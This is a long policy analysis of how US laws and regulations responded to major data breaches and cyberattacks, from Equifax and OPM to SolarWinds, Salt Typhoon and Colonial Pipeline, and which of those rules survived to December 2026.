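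The first change Congress made to consumer law after Equifax disclosed the breach was to remove a protection. Many financial contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and bar them from joining a class action. In July 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that stopped firms from using these clauses to block class actions. The House voted to overturn it on 25 July, before Equifax knew about the breach. In September the public noticed a similar clause in the terms of the free monitoring that Equifax was offering to victims, and the company withdrew the clause. The Senate still voted to overturn the rule on 24 October, with Vice President Pence breaking a tie, and President Trump signed the resolution on 1 November. The CFPB cannot issue a similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

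The repeal had little effect on claims against Equifax, since the rule would have applied only to contracts signed from March 2018. But it shows how little the scandal had changed the priorities of the Republicans, who controlled both chambers and the White House and had made deregulation a central goal. The financial industry won this vote less than seven weeks after the disclosure, though Coffee would expect industry to be weakest just after a crisis.

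After the Equifax breach, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner introduced a bill in January 2018 with automatic penalties for credit bureaus that lost data, starting at $100 for each person affected. They calculated that Equifax would have owed at least $1.5 billion. The bill never came to a vote, and neither did a new version in 2019.

The one general protection Congress enacted was the free credit freeze. A freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's credit file, so a thief cannot easily open an account in that person's name. California created a right to freeze credit files in 2001 and other states followed, but in many of them credit bureaus could charge for each freeze. In May 2018 Congress made freezes free nationwide, in a banking law whose main purpose was to loosen Dodd-Frank. That law raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision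 from $50 billion to $250 billion.

Reformers got the free credit freeze provision because it was attached to legislation the majority wanted. It also overrode state freeze laws. This caused far less of a fight than breach notification had, probably because the free freezes were at least as generous as what most states offered. The provision took effect in September 2018. It leaves consumers to protect themselves and does not require credit bureaus to secure their files.

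Regulators first imposed that kind of duty on Equifax alone. In July 2019 the company settled with the FTC, the CFPB and most of the states for at least $575 million and up to $700 million, including up to $425 million for consumers. The FTC could not fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so the federal penalty of $100 million went to the CFPB. Equifax also agreed to run a security programme, have its board certify the programme every year and pay for outside assessments for 20 years.

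New York moved faster than the federal agencies. Its financial regulator had introduced detailed security rules for banks and insurers in March 2017, six months before Equifax disclosed the breach. Within two weeks of the disclosure, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced that credit bureaus would have to follow the rules too, and the bureaus had to begin complying in November 2018.

The FTC used New York's rules as a model when it revised its Safeguards Rule, which covers credit bureaus and other financial companies that are not banks. The old version required a security programme but left the contents largely to each company. In October 2021 the FTC adopted a new version that requires encryption, a second login check besides a password, and regular scans for known weaknesses. It comes closer than anything else in this history to addressing what went wrong at Equifax. But the FTC had begun its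 review in 2016, before the breach, and companies did not have to meet most of the new requirements until June 2023. Since May 2024 they have also had to report thefts of data on 500 or more consumers to the FTC.

### What remains in force in 2026

| Response | Took effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's notification law | July 2003 | In force: a lasting rule |
| Notification laws in the other 49 states | 2005 to 2018 | In force: lasting rules |
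| Notification rules for veterans' records | 2007 | In force: a lasting rule |
| Notification duty for health care | September 2009 | In force: a lasting rule, though not a response to one breach |
| CFPB rule on arbitration | Never applied | Repealed in 2017 |
| Free credit freezes | September 2018 | In force: a lasting rule |
| New York's security rules for credit bureaus | November 2018 | In force: a lasting rule |
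| Equifax settlement | 2019 | Binds Equifax alone, until about 2039 |
| Main parts of the revised Safeguards Rule | June 2023 | In force: provisional until June 2028 |
| General federal breach notification law | Never passed | Does not exist |

The lasting general duties to disclose a breach are in state law. Federal duties cover particular kinds of record or company, such as hospitals and lenders, so a private company outside those industries usually has only state law to follow when it loses customers' data. Most of the responses to these breaches had a forerunner in a state law, an earlier bill or a review already under way, which supports Kingdon and the part of Romano's argument about recycled proposals. Few of the responses dealt with the weakness that had let the thieves in.

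Coffee's prediction that industry will wear a rule down after the crisis does not fit the notification laws well. California's legislature has strengthened its law several times. Since 2012 organisations have had to send the attorney general a copy of any notice that goes to more than 500 residents, a change similar to one Simitian proposed in 2009. After Google waited from March to October 2018 to disclose a breach, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2019) considered a bill that would have set a 45-day deadline. The bill did not become law, but since January 2026 companies have had 30 days to disclose a breach.

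Other states have been slower. Rhode Island did not change its 2005 law for about a decade, and Stephen Ucci, a legislator who worked on the replacement, says in Government Technology's *Legislating Cybersecurity* that members fought over every piece of it. Workplace Privacy Report (2026) found that states were still trying to tighten their laws this year, although bills in Connecticut, Hawaii and Oklahoma failed. Companies have probably put up with these laws because the duty costs them nothing until a breach occurs.

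Congress still has not agreed on a national standard. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported in September that three major privacy proposals had run into disputes over how far they should override state law. The parties split on the same point in June, at a House subcommittee hearing on the latest proposal, the Republican SECURE Data Act. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*, the Democrat Frank Pallone accuses its sponsors of overriding consumer protections to benefit large technology companies. Even a new privacy law might not replace state rules on breaches. Under one proposal, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *One Federal Privacy Bill to Rule Them All*, companies would still have to follow the states' breach notification laws.

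## Case histories: espionage against governments, from the personnel office to Salt Typhoon

The thieves who stole data from ChoicePoint and Target wanted money, while intelligence services want officials' email, personnel files and phone records, and try to stay unnoticed. The public seldom feels the harm, so members of Congress hear little about it from voters. But the government is often the victim, and a president can respond without Congress by giving orders to federal agencies and changing their terms for buying software, though the next president can undo both.

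### Personnel records and the laws of 2015

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's employment records, announced that hackers had copied files on 4.2 million current and former employees. In July it announced a larger theft, of background checks. Applicants for a security clearance must describe their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign friends, so the files could help a foreign government choose whom to blackmail or recruit. OPM's director resigned the day after the second announcement.

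OPM's inspector general had criticised the agency's security for years, and reported in November 2014 that 11 of its major computer systems had no valid security authorisation. The hackers got in with a contractor's login, and OPM did not yet require most users to prove their identity a second way, such as with a smart card.

The White House gave agencies 30 days to fix the most obvious weaknesses. By the end of July the share of civilian agency users who logged in with a smart card or a similar check had risen from 42 to 72 per cent. In December Congress added a package of cybersecurity measures to the annual spending bill.

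One part of the package gave federal civilian agencies a year to encrypt sensitive data and to require a second login check for administrators and anyone connecting remotely. These requirements address the weakness that the hackers used. An agency head can exempt a system by certifying that compliance would be too burdensome. But Congress set no end date, and the requirements have lasted through three changes of president since they took effect in December 2016.

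The better-known part was the 2015 information-sharing law, which was what remained of a more ambitious plan. In 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set mandatory security standards for companies that run essential services such as power and water. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The sponsors made the standards voluntary, but in August 2012 the bill still won only 52 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, and a second attempt in November won 51. President Obama then ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency, to write a voluntary security framework.

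Information sharing was the part that business liked. In March 2015, three months before OPM announced the first theft, senators introduced the bill that became that year's law. A week after the announcement, Senate leaders tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and fell four votes short. In October the Senate passed it 74–21. Kingdon's theory predicts this sequence, in which a crisis helps the sponsors of an existing proposal. But OPM's main failing was its own weak security, which better tips from private companies would not have fixed. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, called the bill a surveillance measure because companies could pass customers' data to the government along with the technical details.

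The law lets a company share the address of a server that attackers are using, or a sample of their code, with the government or another company without fear of a lawsuit over the sharing. The protection also covers antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Sharing is voluntary, and the law firm Ropes & Gray's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes that companies do not have to report incidents or ransom payments either. Congress tried to close this gap for essential services with CIRCIA.

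Congress gave the law a ten-year sunset clause, and it expired on 1 October 2025 as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. According to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), a later extension ran to the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill passed at the start of that month moved the date to 11 December. The law has lapsed twice in all, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of 6 December 2026, it was due to expire in five days unless Congress extended it again.

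Hardly anyone wants the law to end. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, and Trump's cyber officials have asked Congress for a simple extension. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not.

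The obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He says that CISA, the agency, pressed social media companies to suppress lawful speech under Biden, which the Biden administration denied. He will accept a long renewal only with an amendment that forbids such pressure. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Two of the renewal bills would rename the law.

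In this case, the best-organised lobby in the field has failed for more than a year to overcome the opposition of one committee chairman, who has an unrelated grievance. That runs counter to Coffee's reasoning, which implied that sunset clauses favour the better-organised side.

The practical harm so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Either companies expect Congress to keep renewing the protection, or they never needed it as much as they said.

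### SolarWinds and the software suppliers

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that technical staff use to monitor their networks. Officers of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the system on which SolarWinds assembled Orion and inserted their own code. The company then signed the altered updates with its digital certificate and sent them to customers from March 2020. About 18,000 organisations installed them, which gave the Russians a hidden way in. They used it against only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Customers who updated promptly, as is usually advised, were more exposed than those who did not.

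FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered the SolarWinds attack in December 2020, before SolarWinds or the government did, and announced it. According to the Futurum Group's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Work Toward Disclosure Bill for Cybersecurity Breaches*, executives from FireEye and Microsoft later told Congress that no law had required them to come forward. State notification laws covered only personal information, and some federal contracts made it harder for suppliers to tell the government what they knew. Lawmakers soon began work on the reporting bill that led to CIRCIA.

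President Biden moved first. On 12 May 2021 he signed Executive Order 14028, which told agencies to encrypt their data and adopt a second login check within 180 days, and told officials to remove contract terms that stopped suppliers from sharing information about threats. It also set out to change how companies write the software that the government buys. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) traces most of what followed:

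- **February 2022:** NIST published a framework of secure ways to develop software.
- **September 2022:** the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies to get a signed statement, or attestation, from each software supplier that it followed NIST's practices. A second memo amended the instructions in 2023.
- **June 2024:** agencies began to collect attestations for critical software, and for other software that September, after CISA had published a standard form.
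- **16 January 2025:** four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which told CISA to check the forms centrally and told officials to write the duty into federal contract rules.
- **6 June 2025:** President Trump's Executive Order 14306 struck out those additions.
- **23 January 2026:** the budget office rescinded both of its earlier memos.

The attestation duty took more than three years to take effect and remained in force for less than two. A supplier must now provide a statement only if an agency asks for one.

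In the January memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, budget director Vought (2026) called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said they had ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from designing checks to suit their own risks. This main defence of the withdrawal is a serious one, because signing a form does not make software safer, and a company might reasonably prefer to spend the money on engineers.

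Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, a software security industry body, gave a different account in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He mostly objects that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. Suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices, without documentary proof, and one statement covered the whole government. If each agency now writes its own form, suppliers will have more paperwork. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects the forms to multiply, and reports that some agencies had already begun to alter the standard one.

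Lipner answers the charge that the form was burdensome better than the charge that it was unproven, because a statement that is easy to sign may prove little. Neither Vought nor Lipner offers data on whether suppliers who signed it had safer software. The form did cover the right weakness, since suppliers had to confirm that they protected the systems on which they built their products, which is where the Russians had got into SolarWinds. A company that lied on the form also risked legal action. But agencies collected the forms for only about 19 months, too short a time to learn whether they worked.

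Parts of the programme survive. Trump did not revoke Executive Order 14028, and agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware. The duties on agencies' own systems turned five in November 2026, so they appear to count, narrowly, as lasting rules, although they largely repeat what Congress had required after the OPM breach. A proposal to put software attestations into federal contract rules has been open since 2023, and its adoption is doubtful.

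Trump kept some conditions on suppliers. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) instructs NIST to update its guidance on secure software. It also tells officials to write contract rules requiring companies that sell internet-connected consumer devices to the government to put a federal security label on them by January 2027.

### What companies must tell investors

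In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that the company had claimed on its website to have strong password rules and secure development practices while its staff were describing serious failings to one another.

In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He rejected the agency's argument that a law on internal accounting controls also covers cybersecurity, and threw out the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. He let the fraud claim over the statement on the company's website continue. On 20 November 2025, under a Trump-appointed chairman, the SEC dropped the rest of the case and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

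The end of the lawsuit did not affect the disclosure rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023, by three votes to two, as its main response to the breaches of those years. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The US attorney general can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. The reporting duty applies whatever the intruders took, so it covers some thefts that state notification laws miss. Most companies had to comply from December 2023.

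Critics argued that early disclosure would help attackers and could interfere with investigations. Republicans in Congress introduced a resolution to overturn the rule in November 2023, but it did not pass. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to remove the four-day requirement. The rule was still binding in November 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, cited it in an order as a duty that many carriers already had. The rule can't pass the five-year test before December 2028. It has lasted longer than the software attestations partly because the SEC issued it through notice and comment, which makes it harder to repeal.

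### The review board and Exchange Online

Executive Order 14028 also led DHS to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in September 2021. The board was a panel of officials and private experts who would investigate major incidents much as federal investigators examine plane crashes. It could not fine anyone or compel a company to give evidence. Biden ordered the board to review SolarWinds first, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and never published a review of SolarWinds.

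The Cyber Safety Review Board's third and most influential review covered the breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. In May and June 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed activity logs that Microsoft charged extra for.

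DHS published the board's report on 2 April 2024. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the finding that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The board blamed the breach on a series of avoidable errors and made recommendations to Microsoft and every other large cloud provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility at a House hearing that June, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. No agency made the recommendations binding, so the Exchange Online breach has not produced a lasting rule.

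The board's next subject was Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group inside American telephone networks. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes his stated aim of ending "the misuse of resources" and reports that members could reapply. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that the new leadership should be able to choose its own members or decide whether such a board was the best way to examine intrusions.

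The department could have let the members finish the inquiry before dismissing them, though Green had a point, since the previous administration had chosen them. One dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the review was at an early stage and that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. Katie Moussouris, a former member, thought any successors would probably have to start again. At a House hearing that week, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, repeated the Biden administration's request that Congress establish the board by law and make it independent of DHS.

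Congress has not done so. In November 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta 2026) reported a new proposal for a board that would also cover AI.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Journalists revealed the Salt Typhoon intrusions in September 2024. The hackers had entered at least eight American communications companies as part of a campaign that reached dozens of countries. US officials said the hackers could locate millions of people and record calls at will, and their targets included Trump. They had also reportedly reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Their methods were often ordinary. The FCC said in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

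On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC's Democratic majority adopted a ruling based on a 1994 wiretap law, which requires carriers to ensure that anyone who intercepts calls within their "switching premises" has legal authority. The majority interpreted this as a general duty to keep intruders out. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second login check, and that failing to patch known flaws would appear to break the law. The ruling took effect at once. The FCC also proposed detailed rules that would require carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies and others to write and follow security plans.

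Three trade associations petitioned against the ruling in February, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, defended it. In October the associations sent the FCC a list of improvements that carriers had made voluntarily, including faster patching, tighter access controls and more sharing of threat data. On 20 November, the day the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw the ruling and the proposed rules.

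The new majority argued first that the ruling was unlawful. It said that the FCC could enforce the wiretap law only through formal rules, that "switching premises" did not cover a carrier's whole network, and that courts usually take "interception" to mean capturing a message in transit, not copying stored data. It also objected that the previous commission had not sought public comment.

The sole Democrat, Anna Gomez, replied that the text plainly obliges carriers to prevent unauthorised interception and that the FCC has the power to implement it. She also said that she had offered to work on a bipartisan rulemaking to seek public comment and clarify the duties, but her colleagues declined (Gomez, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). Because the FCC withdrew the ruling, no court will decide which reading is right. The limit to switching premises does look like a problem for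 the ruling. But the lack of public comment was a reason to hold a proper rulemaking, and the FCC cancelled that too. It had never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the comment period never opened.

The majority also argued that the ruling would not work. It called the duty vague, said it applied equally to carriers of every size and risk, and warned that it would replace cooperation with box-ticking. Chairman Brendan Carr said intelligence officials had told him that regulation at that moment would discourage companies from cooperating. The trade associations agreed, saying in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that carriers need agility to respond to complex threats.

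The record only partly supports this. A small rural carrier faces different risks than AT&T does, and a company that fears penalties may be slower to admit finding intruders. But the carriers' voluntary improvements closely resemble the measures in the ruling, so the dispute was largely about whether the FCC should be able to require them. Gomez noted that voluntary cooperation had also been the policy before Salt Typhoon. The carriers also reported their progress while they were asking the FCC to withdraw a binding duty, so it is hard to know whether they would have done as much without it.

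The withdrawal has some features of regulatory capture. The FCC did what the regulated companies had asked and relied largely on their account of their progress. But Carr had dissented from the ruling in January, before the associations filed their petition, so lobbying was probably not decisive. The FCC also imposed other security duties in 2025, including on companies that operate undersea cables.

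### Who can cancel a rule, and whom it binds

| Response | Legal form | Took effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and login rules for agencies | Statute | December 2016 | In force: a lasting rule |
| 2015 information-sharing law | Statute with a sunset clause | December 2015 | Voluntary, and due to expire on 11 December |
| Agency security duties in Executive Order 14028 | Executive order | November 2021 | Not revoked by the 2025 order: apparently a lasting rule |
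| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | September 2021 | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
| Software attestations | Budget-office memo | June 2024 | Withdrawn in January 2026 |
| SEC disclosure rule | Agency rule | December 2023 | Provisional until December 2028 |
| FCC ruling on network security | Agency ruling without public comment | January 2025 | Withdrawn in November 2025 |

The Biden administration acted fast after these breaches, and the Trump administration reversed much of that work within about a year of taking office. But only this transition clearly shows the pattern. In 2017 Trump kept the voluntary framework that Obama had ordered after the 2012 bill failed, and told federal agencies to use it. Two of the measures that Trump's officials undid in 2025, the FCC ruling and the additions to the attestation programme, also dated from Biden's final week, too late to build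 support.

Who a duty binds seems to matter as much as its legal form. The executive duties on federal agencies, which no company has a reason to lobby against, have mostly survived, while those on software suppliers and telephone carriers are gone. Coffee would expect this pattern, although software suppliers were less hostile to the attestations than Vought's memo suggests.

The withdrawn rules addressed the causes of the breaches they responded to, unlike the notification laws that followed ChoicePoint. The attestations covered the systems that software companies use to build their products, and the FCC's ruling covered unpatched flaws and weak logins. Congress had addressed the cause of the OPM breach just as directly, but through a statute that applied only to the government.

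## Case histories: ransomware and the shutdown of essential services

Ransomware gangs have to reveal their attacks to collect a ransom, whereas spies try to stay hidden. Ransomware can also shut down services that people use every day. Birkland's research suggests that such sudden, visible harm should produce rules more readily than the quiet theft of files. Attacks on fuel, water and medical payments are a good test of this because each industry has a different regulator.

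### Colonial Pipeline and the emergency directives

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. The company's 5,500 miles of pipe carry about 45 per cent of the fuel the East Coast uses. A criminal group called DarkSide got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Its software locked business systems such as billing, not the equipment that moves fuel, but the company shut the whole pipeline because it did not know how far the intruders had reached.

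Joseph Blount, the chief executive, agreed to pay 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The gang's unlocking tool was slow, and staff relied largely on the company's own backups. Fuel began to flow again on 12 May. By then drivers had rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations in the south-east and most of those in Washington, DC, had run dry. In June the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million.

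The Colonial attack was one of several major ransomware attacks in mid-2021. A week later, ransomware forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computers. At the end of May it stopped plants belonging to JBS, one of the world's largest meat processors, which paid an $11 million ransom. In July an attack through Kaseya, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, reached as many as 1,500 businesses. Financial firms reported to the US Treasury $590 million in suspected ransomware payments for the first half of 2021, more than for all of 2020. Officials would have had reasons to act that summer even without the Colonial attack, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it the "galvanizing event" for several agencies.

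TSA had held authority over pipeline security since 2001, but until the Colonial Pipeline attack it relied on voluntary guidelines and did not track which companies followed them. Its pipeline security office had six staff in 2018. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its network, a delay that its chief executive, Joseph Blount, blamed on the pandemic and an office move.

On 27 May, 20 days after the attack, TSA issued its first directive. Operators of the most important pipelines had to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. They also had 30 days to compare their defences with the old guidelines and report the gaps. In July, TSA issued a second directive requiring specific defences against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of network design. It kept most of the text secret to avoid helping attackers.

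Operators objected strongly to the second directive. They said TSA had hardly consulted them and had set deadlines for patches and password changes with office computers in mind. Equipment that controls valves and pumps may run for years without a restart, and an update at the wrong moment can stop the flow of fuel. In July 2022 TSA replaced the list of measures with required results, such as keeping an intruder in the office network from reaching the control system. TSA must now approve each operator's plan for achieving them. It had also extended the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours.

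The rewrite shows some signs of capture, since the regulated companies asked for it and got much of what they wanted. But the new version still covered the main weaknesses, including the poor login controls that had let DarkSide into Colonial. It looks more like officials repairing a rule they had written in haste than like capture, and Coffee expects industry to get the flaws in such rules removed quickly.

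Railways had less success with their objections. Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told a House committee in November 2021 that TSA's planned rail directives were unnecessary and that TSA had not answered the industry's own proposal (Progressive Railroading, *TSA's new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR's Farmer tells Congress*). TSA issued the directives the next month.

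Each directive lasts about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them. It has issued more than 20 for pipelines and railways, and in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described pipeline operators as subject to them. The duty to report incidents therefore reached five years in May 2026 and is a lasting rule. The security measures, which date from July 2021, appear to have lasted as well.

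Emergency directives are among the easiest legal duties to end, yet the pipeline directives have outlived the software attestations and the FCC's ruling on telephone networks. There are few pipeline operators, and they have already paid for many of the changes. They would also struggle to argue publicly for weaker security after the fuel shortages of 2021.

### The permanent rule for pipelines

On 6 November 2024, the day after Trump won a second term, TSA (2024) announced a proposal to put the directives' requirements into a permanent rule. David Pekoske, who then ran TSA, said the agency had worked closely with industry on it. Under the proposed rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, pipeline and rail operators would have to run a programme for managing cyber risk, while certain bus companies would only have to report incidents.

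The proposal covers about 293 operators: 115 pipelines, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year per operator, although the bus companies would pay far less than the pipelines.

The comment period closed in February 2025, and as of June 2026 TSA had not issued a final rule. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three TSA actions for the year, on identity cards, drones and background checks for transport workers, but not the pipeline rule. The omission does not mean DHS has abandoned the rule, and the department's inspector general has recommended that TSA finish it. But TSA has little reason to hurry while the directives impose most of the same duties. The Congressional Research Service also warns that Trump's order to cut regulations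 could delay the rule.

The Coast Guard did finish a rule, which it published on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The rule took effect that July and requires ports and US-flagged ships to report incidents, train staff and, by July 2027, submit security plans. Trump's officials left it in place, although they undid other measures from Biden's last week in office. Unlike the FCC's ruling, it went through public comment and rested on a maritime security statute that Congress amended in 2018. It cannot count as lasting before July 2030, and the Coast Guard has considered giving ships two to five more years to comply.

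### CIRCIA: a reporting law without a rule

While TSA was writing directives, Congress was working on a requirement that every essential industry report cyber incidents. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up by Congress, had already recommended a national incident-reporting law in March 2020, months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds attack. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) traces CIRCIA to concern after the SolarWinds and Colonial breaches that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents. Colonial, for example, called the FBI on the day of the attack but did not contact CISA, as Brandon Wales, then the agency's acting director, told senators the following week.

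In July 2021 Senators Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins introduced a bill that would have given companies 24 hours to report an incident and let officials fine them up to 0.5 per cent of annual revenue for each day of delay. A dispute over which businesses should have to report kept a later version out of the annual defence bill that December.

The law that Biden signed on 15 March 2022 gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and contains no such fines. A company that fails to report first receives a request for information and then a subpoena. CISA can refer the company to the attorney general only if it ignores the subpoena. The government can also bar it from federal contracts. Industry therefore won its largest concessions while Congress was still writing the law, earlier than Coffee's theory would suggest.

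When companies do report, the public cannot obtain their reports under freedom of information law, and regulators cannot use the reports as evidence in enforcement cases. In Poireault (2026), *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks warns that these protections do not cover the incident itself or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena.

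CISA's proposal would require an organisation to report serious incidents if it worked in one of 16 sectors, from dams to food, and was too big to count as a small business. Hospitals, communications providers and some others could be covered whatever their size. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, including some 72,000 defence contractors that already have to report incidents to the Defense Department. Organisations would have to report a serious incident even if it affected only systems with no role in the essential service.

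| Step | Deadline or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 15 March 2024, by statute | CISA published it on 4 April 2024 |
| Final rule | 4 October 2025, by statute | Missed |
| Final rule | May 2026, set in August 2025 | Missed |
| Final rule | September 2026, set in July 2026 | Missed: CISA sent it to the White House on 1 October |

Before the statutory deadline arrived, CISA postponed its final data breach reporting rule to 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). It then planned a new round of public meetings, which a funding lapse at DHS delayed until June 2026. The agency was also short of staff. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that CISA was still recruiting while it finished the rule.

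Trump's limit on new regulations is probably not the main cause of the delay, because DHS lists the CIRCIA rule as wholly or partly exempt from his order. The statutory deadline may have helped keep the rule from being abandoned. A pipeline cybersecurity rule for which Congress set no deadline has stalled.

The CIRCIA rule was still under White House review on 10 November, and CISA does not appear to have published it by 6 December. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. Because the government classes the rule as major, it cannot take effect until at least 60 days after publication. Even if CISA had published it on 6 December, companies would not have had to report until February 2027, five years and nine months after the Colonial attack. Until the rule takes effect, reporting incidents to CISA is voluntary for most companies that TSA's directives do not cover, though Mascellino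 reports that the agency is encouraging it.

### The case for delay

The best argument for delay is that companies already report too often to too many agencies. In 2023 a federal council counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a pipeline terminal at a port, which could have to report to the Coast Guard "without delay", to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's proposal, and to CISA again within 72 hours under CIRCIA. Each requirement has its own definition of an incident. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, describes the same problem for energy and water companies. Some companies have told Congress's auditors that regulatory compliance takes up to half of their staff's time.

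Congress anticipated this problem in CIRCIA, which exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it has given another agency "substantially similar" information on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Andrew Garbarino, a senior House Republican on cybersecurity, urged CISA to be more flexible.

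In the first three days of a ransomware attack, reporting also takes time from the staff who understand the network, who are trying to expel the intruders and restore backups and may not yet know what happened. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes how companies raised this problem at the June meetings. Some participants wanted CISA to drop the size test, so that a company would not have to report merely because it was large. Others predicted that vague criteria would bury the agency in trivial reports. CISA replied that a company could report what it knew and add the rest later. On most other points it asked critics to suggest better wording and made no commitments.

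Several participants worried about the security of the reports, which might describe a company's network and its unfixed weaknesses. CISA would hold thousands of these reports. The Congressional Research Service answers that the weaknesses exist whether or not a company reports them, but a large collection of reports would be a far better target than any single company's files. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants.

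These are good arguments for a narrower rule, but not for having none. Waiting has not reduced the duplication, which has grown since 2022 as the SEC's and the Coast Guard's reporting duties took effect. Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, called the matter "a coordination problem inside the government", which means agencies could work it out among themselves after companies start reporting. It is also unclear how many facilities face overlapping duties.

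CISA estimates that industry would pay $1.4 billion over 11 years. The average of about $400 a year for each organisation looks modest, although those that suffer an attack would pay more. Meanwhile, outside the industries that TSA's directives cover, CISA usually learns of an attack on a private company only if the victim or another agency chooses to report it, so it may be unable to warn the next target.

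A generous exemption for companies that already report elsewhere would answer the strongest objection to the rule. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Fein and colleagues, however, expect the main requirements to change little. Until CISA publishes the text, nobody outside the government can judge whether the extra time improved the rule or only weakened it.

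### Water: a requirement that lasted seven months

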